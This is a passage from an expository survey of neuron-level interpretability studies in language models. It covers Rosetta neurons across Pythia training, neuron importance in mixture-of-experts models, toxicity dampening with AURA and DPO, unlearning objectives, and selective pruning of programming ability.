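The Pythia models let us separate the effect of model size from the effect of token count. Every size trained on about 2 million tokens per step, so checkpoints from the same step were trained on the same amount of data. For each of five sizes, Dravid and colleagues compared two training runs that started from different random seeds. At seven points in training, they counted the Rosetta neurons shared by the two runs, which are pairs of neurons, one from each run, that are each other's best match. The table omits two of the later checkpoints, where the counts changed little.

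| Model | Neurons | Untrained | 2B tokens | 21B | 52B | 300B | Share at 300B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 194 | 513 | 517 | 17% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 704 | 784 | 778 | 13% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,072 | 1,394 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 2,905 | 3,186 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 3,787 | 5,154 | 5,178 | 5% |

At 300 billion tokens, the largest model had 32 times as many neurons as the smallest but only 10 times as many Rosetta neurons. The fitted exponent was 0.68, within the range that Dravid and colleagues found across model families. Larger models therefore have a smaller share of Rosetta neurons even when the number of training tokens is the same.

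More tokens had little effect after the early part of training. From 52 to 300 billion tokens, an almost sixfold increase, the count in the 410M model rose by 24. The count in the 70M model changed most, rising 10%.

The result depends on the checkpoint. At 2 billion tokens, the two 410M runs shared 9,770 neurons, almost twice as many as at the end of training. The number then dropped to 3,787 before partly recovering, and the 160M model had a similar peak. Measurements at 2 billion tokens alone would give an exponent of 1.11, which would suggest that the share of Rosetta neurons grows with model size.

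Dravid and colleagues do not explain this swing. Perhaps both runs first learn simple regularities, such as which words are common, and many neurons take on similar roles before they specialise. That would fit two earlier results. The units of a ResNet-50 were clearest after the first pass through the data, and most of the neurons that distinguished German from English early in Pythia's training soon stopped doing so. But the German result comes from the 70M model, whose Rosetta count has no early peak at any of these checkpoints.

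The experiment also stops at 410 million parameters, while the power law extends to about 30 billion. By 52 billion tokens, the 410M model had trained on 127 tokens per parameter. Pythia-12B trains on only 25 in its whole run. If counts settle at a certain number of tokens per parameter, its count might still have been changing when training ended. The table gives some reason to doubt that counts settle this way, because the 14M model settled no earlier than the 410M one, although it had nearly 30 times as many tokens per parameter. A direct test would need two runs of a much larger model.

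### Neurons keep changing after the count settles

A stable count doesn't mean that the neurons themselves are stable. The 5,154 neurons that matched at 52 billion tokens could be largely different from the 5,178 that matched at 300 billion. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, followed individual neurons through training. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers scored the importance of neuron $i$ as

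$$I_i = \lVert v_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\, m_{i,t})^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's output vector, $m_{i,t}$ is its activation on token $t$, and $p_t$ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert on that token, which is zero if the router picks other experts. The score measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream over a set of texts.

They ranked the neurons in each layer by this score at successive checkpoints and correlated the rankings. They did the same for whole experts, using the sum of each expert's neuron scores. The first model, OLMoE, has 34 checkpoints from 20 billion to 5 trillion tokens, and the second, OpenMoE, has seven from 200 billion to 1.1 trillion.

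| Correlation between rankings | OLMoE neurons | OLMoE experts | OpenMoE neurons | OpenMoE experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| First and last checkpoint (mean) | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Expert totals can hide changes among neurons. If an expert had two neurons whose scores went from 5 and 1 to 1 and 5, its total would still be 6. Summing also explains part of the gap in steadiness between experts and single neurons across neighbouring checkpoints, because a sum over the 1,024 neurons of an OLMoE expert would be steadier than any one neuron even if the changes were pure noise.

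Two checks by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the changes are not just noise. In the first, they compared changes on two separate sets of texts. Among the largest 1% of changes in OLMoE, 89% of neurons moved in the same direction on both sets, against 71% for all changes. In the second, they found that the neurons inside experts can reorganise even when the router hardly changes. Counting each layer and type of text separately, they found 240 cases in OLMoE in which the router redirected at most 5% of its traffic over an interval but the neuron rankings correlated at less than 0.90. Of these, 209 met both conditions again on new texts.

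Over the whole of training, though, the expert rankings changed nearly as much as the neuron rankings. Expert totals mainly obscure changes over shorter intervals, and even neighbouring OLMoE checkpoints are about 150 billion tokens apart on average.

The type of text a neuron matters for may be more stable than its rank. After 20 billion tokens, the top neurons for two samples of the same kind of text, such as code or mathematics, overlapped far more than those for different kinds, and they continued to do so throughout training. A neuron's importance can also change while what it detects stays the same, for instance if its output vector grows. A neuron could therefore keep its match in another model while moving far up or down the ranking, so the results for Pythia and OLMoE don't contradict each other.

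### When a concept neuron forms and when neurons die

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) changed the transformer architecture in *TopK Language Models* to watch one concept take shape. After every layer except the last two, their models keep only the 64 largest values in the residual stream and set the others to zero. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of this stream, not a hidden unit of an MLP. Such a coordinate has no special status in an ordinary transformer, but here the cut-off acts on individual coordinates, which encourages features to align with them. The same coordinate can also be followed through every layer and checkpoint without training a sparse autoencoder for each.

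Over the first billion or so tokens (1,000 of 20,000 training steps), coordinate 894 responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers. Later it did so in nearly all layers. Part of this spread may be persistence, because the residual stream carries a value from one layer to the next as long as the value is not cut.

This is a single example, and the coordinate's label is imprecise. When Takahashi and colleagues raised the coordinate's value in layer 22, a story that began "Once upon a time" turned into a passage about a power plant, a challenging project and a huge engine. The architecture also worsens performance, which makes the models less representative. In the largest one, perplexity rose from 9.3 to 11.6, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing.

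Neurons can also die within the first billion tokens. Cetin and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with a penalty on activations, and most of the neurons that died had done so by about step 1,000 of 30,000. They counted a neuron as dead at a given step if it was inactive on all of that step's million or so tokens, a much smaller sample than the 20 million tokens used for OPT, so some of these neurons could detect rare patterns.

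When Cetin and colleagues trained without the penalty for 5,000 steps and then phased it in over another 5,000, almost no neurons died. But the model ended up with 108 active neurons per token and layer instead of 29, even though the final penalty was 15 times as strong. The same architecture and data can produce very different numbers of dead neurons, depending on what happens in the first few billion tokens. This is another reason not to treat the number of dead neurons as a measure of how many concepts the data contains.

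### Using one neuron to choose training data

A neuron can also be used to select data. Dravid and colleagues tried this with a Rosetta neuron in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. To find it, they matched Pythia with OPT on general text and had a language model label the neurons from the passages that activate them most. They then picked the neuron with the strongest activations among those labelled as JavaScript.

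They applied it to CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages, with about 6% of its tokens in JavaScript. They scored each function by the neuron's average activation over its tokens and kept the highest-scoring functions until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They then continued training GPT2-1.5B, which had seen little code, on the selected functions and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript. For comparison, they selected the same amount of data in three other ways: at random, by the true labels, and with another neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript but had no match in OPT.

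| Selection method | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The Rosetta neuron did practically as well as the true labels. The difference in perplexity was smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about ±0.05.

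However, most of the improvement came from training on code of any kind. Training on random functions achieved 84% of the total drop in perplexity. Judged by F1 alone, the non-Rosetta neuron's selection would have looked almost worthless, because the neuron found hardly more JavaScript than chance. Yet training on that selection closed over half of the remaining gap. The neuron favoured PHP and other web-related code, which evidently also helps a model with JavaScript.

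Other methods can find JavaScript too. Asking Pythia-6.9B to name each function's language also gave an F1 of 0.98, but took twice as long as filtering with a layer-16 neuron, which doesn't require running the second half of the model. DSIR, which compares short word sequences with those in known examples, reached 0.83 and needed JavaScript examples.

This is a harder test than picking JavaScript out of ordinary prose, where almost any code detector would score well, but the collection doesn't include TypeScript, which shares much of JavaScript's syntax. The researchers also knew how much JavaScript to select. Someone filtering unlabelled data would have to guess, and a bad guess would lower precision or recall. The experiment also used only one neuron of each kind, which is too few to show that Rosetta neurons are generally better filters than other neurons.

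### Changing the mixture

All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text, so the matched-token experiment cannot show the effect of a different one. No published study appears to vary only the mixture and then track individual neurons. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) analyses how the share of each kind of text in the training data relates to a model's performance on tasks, not to its individual neurons.

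The capacity model that Dravid and colleagues use to explain their power law predicts that a model trained on a larger share of code should gain neurons for code and lose some for everything else. In the capacity model, a feature's importance depends partly on how often it occurs, and at the optimum, one plus its isolation score is proportional to its importance. If doubling the share of code also doubled the importance of code features, a code feature with an isolation score of 1 would rise to almost 3. It would fall slightly short of 3 because the total budget for isolation stays the same.

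Comparing existing models with different mixtures would not test this cleanly, because developers tend to change other things along with the data. For example, *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a language model trained on 50 billion tokens, 58% of them Tamil. The model also has a new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It produces 1.55 tokens per Tamil word, compared with 9.44 for the Qwen 2.5 tokenizer. Splitting Tamil words into more fragments changes the patterns available for neurons to detect, even if the share of Tamil in the data stays the same.

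Rosetta neurons are weak evidence that many neurons don't depend much on the exact mixture. Two runs of Pythia-160M shared 3,156 neurons, while Pythia-160M and the smallest GPT-2 shared 2,672, or 15% fewer. The drop was modest even though GPT-2 was trained on different text with much less code and also has a different design and tokenizer. Matching doesn't reveal much about the other 90% of neurons, which may be the ones that depend most on the data.

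Developers also change the data between stages of training, and Zhou and colleagues measured neuron importance across those stages on a fixed set of texts. In a third model, Instella, neuron importance rankings changed most during supervised fine-tuning, when a model trains on examples of good answers. Rankings before and after this stage had a mean correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for the two stages before it. In OLMoE, the correlation for fine-tuning was 0.97. The next stage, which trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, left the rankings almost unchanged in both models, with correlations above 0.99. New data therefore doesn't always change the rankings much. But the stages also differ in length and training method, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the data.

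The JavaScript experiment comes closest to the right design. Its versions of GPT2-1.5B shared a starting point, token count and training settings, and differed only in the code they trained on. Comparing their neurons would show whether more JavaScript produces more JavaScript detectors. However, the training updated only a small set of weights added to an already trained model, and the Pythia counts suggest that much of the pattern forms within the first 50 billion tokens. A stronger test would train several models from scratch with different shares of code and compare them at equal token counts.

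## Toxic language: dampening neurons, and what they fail to explain

The studies so far compared neurons across models of different sizes and with different training. In the remaining studies, researchers try to remove something from a model. Toxic language, such as insults, slurs and threats, is a natural target because examples are plentiful and classifiers can score the results. The AURA method roughly halves the toxicity of some language models by turning down neurons that respond to toxic text. But researchers studying how ordinary safety training reduces toxicity found that the most obviously toxic neurons explain only a small part of the reduction.

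### Scoring neurons as toxicity detectors

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treated every neuron as a possible detector of toxic sentences. They ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia and recorded each neuron's highest value in each comment. They then calculated the neuron's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random toxic comment gives a higher value than a random non-toxic one. A neuron unrelated to toxicity scores about 0.5, and one whose values are always higher for toxic comments scores 1.

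Suppose a neuron's highest value is 9 on one toxic comment and 4 on another, and 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1 on five non-toxic comments. Pairing each toxic comment with each non-toxic one gives ten pairs. The toxic comment has the higher value in eight of them, five with the 9 and three with the 4, so the AUROC is 0.8. The real data give a million pairs per neuron.

AURA then multiplies the neuron's value by

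$$\alpha = 1 - 2\,(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 gets a factor of 0.4, so a value of 9 becomes 3.6. An AUROC of 0.55 gives a factor of 0.9, and a perfect detector would get 0. AURA doesn't change neurons with an AUROC of 0.5 or below. In the models that Suau and colleagues tested, the best detectors received factors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.9. Most neurons kept nearly all of their value.

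Suau and colleagues used "neuron" more broadly than is usual in this subject. They took values just before the nonlinearity and also counted the coordinates of each MLP layer's output, which do not form a privileged basis. In gated models, they scored a neuron's two readings of the residual stream separately. By this count, Mistral-7B has about a million neurons, an eighth of them output coordinates. All these values are produced by multiplying by weights, so AURA can build its factors into the weights permanently. The edited model needs no further training and runs as fast as before.

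### Zeroing, a fixed factor and a graded one

The simplest alternative to AURA is to set the $k$ best detectors to zero. Another is to multiply all $k$ by the same factor, such as 0.5. Suau and colleagues compared the three methods on MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

They measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that models often complete offensively. For each of 5,000 openings, the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and a classifier checked them. The toxicity score is the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity on Wikipedia text measures how much the edit harms the model's handling of ordinary language.

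| Method | Neurons changed | Drop in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 5.98 |
| Zeroing | Best $k$ | 1.1 times | 6.04 |
| Zeroing | All above 0.5 | – | Over 1,000 |
| Fixed factor | Best $k$ and factor | 2.3 times | 6.90 |
| Fixed factor | All above 0.5, best factor | – | Over 1,000 |
| AURA | All above 0.5 | 1.8 times | 6.32 |

Zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons raised toxicity as well as perplexity, perhaps because the model was no longer writing normally. Halving was gentler and worked with up to about 4,000 neurons. Both methods broke the model when applied to every neuron above 0.5, because most of these neurons are only slightly better than chance at detecting toxic language and serve other functions. AURA can include them because it barely changes them.

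A well-tuned fixed factor reduced toxicity more than AURA did, but it raised perplexity nearly three times as much. AURA's advantage is that it needs no tuning, while the fixed factor requires a search over two settings for every model.

Suau and colleagues also applied the fixed factor to random sets of neurons, repeating this five times. Perplexity rose, but toxicity hardly changed. The drop in toxicity therefore depends on which neurons they dampen and isn't just a side effect of damaging the model. This control covers only the fixed factor, not AURA. The equivalent for AURA would be to shuffle its factors among the neurons and see whether toxicity still falls.

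### Results by model and size

The next table gives the reduction in toxicity and the change in perplexity for seven models. For zeroing, Suau and colleagues chose the $k$ that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 2.

| Model | AURA: toxicity | AURA: perplexity | Zeroing: toxicity | Zeroing: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 1.3 times lower | −0.96 | 1.1 times lower | −0.17 |
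| MPT-7B | 1.8 | +0.34 | 1.1 | +0.06 |
| MPT-30B | 1.6 | +0.26 | 1.1 | +0.06 |
| Falcon-7B | 2.1 | +0.52 | 1.1 | −0.01 |
| Falcon-40B | 1.6 | +0.24 | 1.0 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.7 | +1.98 | 2.9 | +1.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | +0.72 | 3.7 | +0.54 |

AURA had a smaller effect on the larger Falcon and MPT models than on the smaller ones. It also raised the larger models' perplexity less, so the intervention may have been milder in them. The larger models had more neurons above 0.5, but their best detectors were no better than those of the 7B models. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because GPT2-XL, the smallest model, changed least. Its best detectors were also the weakest. AURA changes more neurons as a model grows, so its smaller effect on larger models is a separate question from why removing one French neuron does less damage in a larger Pythia model.

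Plain zeroing clearly beat AURA on Mistral-7B, reducing toxicity more and raising perplexity less. On Llama 2, it also reduced toxicity far more than AURA, at almost the same perplexity. On the other five models, it did little.

Part of zeroing's advantage comes from the search for the best $k$, which AURA doesn't need. Zeroing also removed more general knowledge from these two models. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Llama 2's score fell from 49.0% to 31.8% with zeroing and to 46.4% with AURA. Mistral's fell from 59.3% to 52.8% with zeroing and to 56.7% with AURA. But AURA did more harm on Falcon-7B, lowering the score from 38.2% to 22.7%, while zeroing had almost no effect. Some of that drop came from the scoring, which marked "The Orioles come from Baltimore" wrong because the expected answer was "Baltimore". Counting such answers as correct reduced the loss from 15.5 points to about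 9.

Llama 2 and Mistral are the only gated models in the table, and Suau and colleagues suggest that this architecture may explain why they behave differently from the others. A gated neuron's activation is the product of two values, so setting either one to zero silences the neuron. Another possibility is that toxicity is more concentrated in Mistral. Its best detectors scored higher than those of Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, and it had fewer neurons that scored above chance. No one has tested either explanation directly yet.

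### What the dampened models still do

People also noticed a reduction in toxicity, though a less dramatic one than the classifier's scores showed. Suau and colleagues showed annotators pairs of continuations, one from each original model and one from its dampened version. The annotators judged the dampened version less toxic in 35% of cases, more toxic in 14%, and no different in the rest. They also found it less coherent with the opening in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, whose perplexity rose the most, they found it less coherent half the time.

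How well dampening works depends on what the example sentences cover. Suau and colleagues tested AURA on Falcon-7B-instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, by adding hostile instructions before the openings. AURA halved toxicity on average. But when the instruction asked for the words of a "combative, unethical, and foolish" person, toxicity fell only from 0.767 to 0.697, far above the 0.385 of the original model without any instruction. The researchers point out that the labels in their data don't quite describe being unethical or foolish.

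Polite instructions reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and by a factor of 2.35 when combined with AURA. AURA alone achieved a factor of 2.2 on this model, so the instructions added little to the dampening.

### Recognising toxicity and producing it

AURA selects neurons while a model reads toxic text, then dampens them while the model writes. A neuron that helps a model recognise an insult may have no role in producing one, and a model needs to recognise insults to moderate comments or respond well to an abusive user. In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue that neuron methods confuse recognising toxic language with producing it. They also report an average AUROC of about 0.55 for single neurons on English comments, compared with 0.63 for classifiers that use a whole layer.

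The average is a weak objection to AURA, which acts mainly on the best detectors and leaves a neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 at 90% of its value. A more serious objection is that a neuron that recognises toxic language may not help produce it. The random-neuron control shows that detectors matter more for toxic output than other neurons do, but not that every detector does.

Shaik and colleagues targeted production by editing the model's last layer, which turns the residual stream into scores for possible next tokens. They split this layer's weights into separate directions, found those most active just before the model writes a toxic token, and weakened them. In their headline result, toxicity fell by 58% and perplexity rose by 3.62. The toxicity reduction is about the same as AURA's on Mistral, but the rise in perplexity is several times larger, although the two figures come from different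 experiments. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, intervene on attention heads instead. They select heads by estimating whether each is necessary and sufficient for toxic output, and report up to 5.34% more toxicity reduction than other methods.

*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) extends neuron dampening to models that take images as well as text, applying AURA's formula to the layers that process both together. It scores the neurons on 2,163 pairs of harmful and harmless answers to images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, dampening cut the share of harmful answers from 45.0% to 4.5%. The dampened model refused to answer 0.2% of the time, compared with 40.7% under a competing method that rewrites unsafe answers.

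Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen compared these factors, calculated from examples with images, with factors calculated from text alone. On the same 313 test cases, both versions gave harmful answers 6% of the time. The text-only version kept 78.7% of the model's score on a general test of image understanding, while the version that used images kept 92.9%. The text-only version also tended to stop early, giving 161 answers shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 from the other version. Very short answers have little room for harmful content, so the harmful rate alone would not have shown how much the text-only version damaged the model.

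The edit also affected much more than toxic language. Harmful financial advice, for example, fell to zero from 32% of answers with one type of image and 44% with another. The formula changed a larger share of neurons than it usually does in text models, and the results are more consistent with a broad change in how the model answers than with the removal of one narrow concept.

### How preference training quiets toxic neurons

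Developers usually reduce toxicity by further training, and one common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The training data are pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred, $y^+$, and one rejected, $y^-$. For each pair, training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. The formula rewards this change in output without specifying which neurons produce it.

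Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for neurons that promote toxic language in GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer's residual stream to tell toxic comments from others, and used its weights as a direction for toxicity. They then searched for the neurons whose output vectors are closest to that direction. Many of these vectors promote swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from GPT-2's residual stream lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

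After DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, GPT-2's toxicity score was 0.208. The training had barely changed any weights, including the toxic output vectors, but the toxic neurons fired less. In GPT-2, tiny changes across earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the values that activate these neurons. In Llama 2, the gating reduced their activation. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

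They supported this by reversing the effect. When they multiplied the reading weights of seven toxic neurons in the DPO-trained GPT-2 by ten, its toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above the original level, without worsening its perplexity. Similar edits to Llama 2 restored between a third and a half of the toxicity that DPO had removed.

This is good evidence that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that DPO worked by quieting them, because a tenfold increase goes well beyond restoring their old activations. Neurons amplified that much could produce toxic text even if they contributed little to it at their usual activations.

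### Patching only the toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much the quieting contributes. They used activation patching, in which researchers copy chosen activations from one model (or one run of a model) into another and observe the effect. They gave the toxic neurons in the original model their average activations from the DPO-trained one and left everything else as it was. If DPO works by quieting these neurons, the patched model should be about as harmless as the DPO-trained model. The share of the effect that the neurons reproduce is

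$$\frac{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}$$

where $T$ is the toxicity score. They patched the 256 neurons in each model whose output vectors were closest to its toxicity direction.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
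| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

A narrower set, containing only neurons that clearly promote toxic words, explained even less. GPT-2 medium had 59 such neurons, and they reproduced 19.7% of the effect. The other three models had between 3 and 14, which reproduced less than 2%.

The share depends on the method. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), attributed 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to dampening toxic neurons. It estimated this share from how far each neuron pushes along the toxicity direction, without rerunning the model. On either estimate, most of the reduction comes from something other than dampening these neurons.

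The toxic neurons still matter far more than their number suggests. In GPT-2 medium, the 256 neurons are 0.26% of all MLP neurons and reproduce almost a quarter of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B they are 0.06% and reproduce 3%. (Yang and colleagues give the toxic neurons' share as under 0.05%, which fits only the narrower sets in the three larger models.)

### Four groups of neurons and many small shifts

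To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much every neuron pushes the residual stream along the toxicity direction, which is the neuron's activation times the component of its output vector in that direction. Either number can be negative, because an output vector can point away from toxicity and smooth nonlinearities such as GELU can give small negative activations. A neuron can therefore reduce toxicity in four ways, as in this invented example.

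| Output vector | Activation before | Activation after | Push before | Push after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity (+1) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Towards toxicity (+1) | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Away from toxicity (−1) | 1.0 | 1.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Away from toxicity (−1) | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Each activation moves by only 0.1, but the total push towards toxicity falls by more than a third. The account based on toxic neurons covers only the first row. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that reduced their push were split almost evenly among the four groups. In GPT-2 medium, where 87% of neurons have negative average activations, 90% of the neurons that reduced their push were in the second and fourth groups.

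DPO reduced the push towards toxicity in between 52% and 58% of neurons and increased it in the others. With enough neurons, even this slight imbalance can matter. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. If all of them shifted by the same tiny amount, 53% towards less toxicity and 47% towards more, about 27,500 shifts towards less toxicity would remain after the rest cancelled out. The 256 toxic neurons would each have to shift more than 100 times as far to match that. Real shifts vary in size, so this only illustrates how small shifts can add up.

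When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups, toxicity fell to between 0.138 and 0.278 in the four models, lower than after DPO in two of them and slightly higher in the other two. But they had chosen these neurons by checking which ones moved in the helpful direction after DPO, so this set, chosen with hindsight from half the network, was likely to reduce toxicity. Patching the neurons that had moved the wrong way raised toxicity, to 0.853 in GPT-2 medium. Together, these results confirm that the toxicity direction predicts which changes help.

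A better test is to predict the changes without looking at the DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons in each group with output vectors most aligned with or against the toxicity direction, and raised or lowered their activations by 1%, whichever should reduce toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models. However, in Llama-3.1-8B, overlap with the original text on a Wikipedia completion task fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 under DPO.

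In their results, changing 50% of the neurons by 5% reduced toxicity less than changing 55% by 1% in every model. In Mistral, the toxicity scores were 0.264 and 0.125, respectively. If the small pushes simply added up, the 5% change should have had a much larger effect, so a sum of pushes along one direction doesn't capture how the later layers respond to these edits.

That direction is also a simplification. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 medium into three directions, for swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, about three quarters of the output vectors pointed towards at least one and away from another. Whether a neuron counts as toxic can therefore depend on the kind of toxicity. The four groups describe how a neuron contributes to one overall measure, not four kinds of feature inside the model.

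### Why AURA can work anyway

AURA's success need not contradict the patching results, because the two methods select neurons differently and change very different numbers of them. AURA selects neurons by what they respond to, while the toxic neurons in the DPO dispute are those whose output vectors promote toxicity. AURA also includes every neuron that detects toxic text better than chance and turns most of them down only slightly, so it resembles DPO's many small shifts more than the removal of a few toxic neurons.

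Zeroing is closer to removing a few neurons, and it hardly reduced toxicity on five of the seven models. Mistral is the exception in both lines of research, since zeroing its best detectors worked very well and its 256 toxic neurons explained more of DPO's effect than those of Llama-3.1 or Gemma. Toxicity may be more localised in Mistral, or the two results may agree by coincidence. The Llama results are less consistent. Zeroing worked well on Llama 2, while the toxic neurons of Llama-3.1 explained little of DPO's effect, but these are different generations of the model.

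AURA also differs from DPO in that it only dampens neurons, and it ignores those that respond more to harmless text. DPO raises the activations of many neurons that push away from toxicity. A natural next experiment would be to test a version of AURA that also strengthens such neurons.

Dampening many neurons can still leave a model able to produce toxic language. AURA permanently edits the weights by multiplying them by factors, none of which was zero, so anyone with the edited weights and the factors could recover the original weights by division. Further training is a more practical risk, because it could raise the dampened values without anyone knowing the factors.

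### Removing toxicity and removing knowledge

Toxicity is a way of using language, and a method that removes it may not work for removing a body of facts. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) compared removing toxicity with removing dangerous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They started from representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a model to move its internal state on dangerous text towards a random direction while keeping its state on ordinary text unchanged. Their version for knowledge compares only the directions of these states, not their lengths.

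The same training objective reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. Atil and colleagues therefore designed another one. They trained a separate toxicity classifier at each of several layers, and then trained the model to minimise

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \sum_{i} (h_i \cdot w_i)^2$$

on toxic text, where $h_i$ is the residual stream at layer $i$ and $w_i$ is that layer's toxicity direction. The loss is zero when the state is at right angles to the toxicity direction in every chosen layer. With nine layers, this reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%.

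Changing several layers was necessary because the toxicity direction changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions at two different layers usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Changing one or two layers of this model had almost no effect on toxicity, while changing larger groups that included middle and late layers reduced it more.

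The comparison supports using different objectives for knowledge and toxicity, but it is limited because it applied the knowledge objective to toxicity without also trying the toxicity objective on knowledge. The knowledge method also had its own problems on Llama-3.1-8B, where its combined score for forgetting and general knowledge was zero, which means general knowledge had dropped to about the level of guessing.

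Atil and colleagues also argue that changing single neurons is unlikely to be enough, because their toxicity classifiers give weight to many coordinates. This is weaker evidence than the patching experiments. The coordinates are in the residual stream, and a single MLP neuron can change thousands of them. The classifiers were also trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading weight over many coordinates. The classifiers' weights are therefore compatible with either a few toxic neurons or many.

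## Programming ability: pruning the neurons one task uses more than another

Programming is a broader target than toxic language. A model that can program has to handle many languages, match brackets and keep track of variables, and it probably uses some of the same mechanisms to read ordinary text. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tested how much programming ability they could remove while keeping the rest of the model working. They chose programming because it is a powerful skill with good datasets and is fairly safe to study. Their method, selective pruning, needs no training. It compares how active each neuron is on code and on other text, then deletes the neurons that are most active on code relative to other text.

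### Scoring neurons by a ratio

The method needs a forget set, here code from GitHub, and a retain set, here the Pile with most of its code filtered out. Pochinkov and Schoots ran each model on samples of 100,000 tokens and summarised every neuron's activations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with one of four statistics:

$$I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\#\{t : z_t > 0\}}{n} \qquad I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t |z_t|$$

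$$I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t^2} \qquad I_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (z_t - \bar z)^2}$$

The first three measure how often or how far a neuron's activation departs from zero, the usual value for most neurons. The last measures how much the activation varies around its average $\bar z$. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 on every token, and another outputs 10 on a tenth of the tokens and 0 on the rest.

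| Neuron | $I_{\text{freq}}$ | $I_{\text{abs}}$ | $I_{\text{rms}}$ | $I_{\text{std}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 on a tenth of tokens | 0.1 | 1 | 3.2 | 3 |

Pochinkov and Schoots mostly used $I_{\text{abs}}$, which gave the most reliable results. A neuron's score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{I(\text{forget set})}{I(\text{retain set}) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Here is an invented ranking of six neurons.

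| What the neuron responds to | $I_{\text{abs}}$ on code | $I_{\text{abs}}$ on other text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Brackets | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| The word "return" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Almost everything, very strongly | 30 | 24 | 1.25 |
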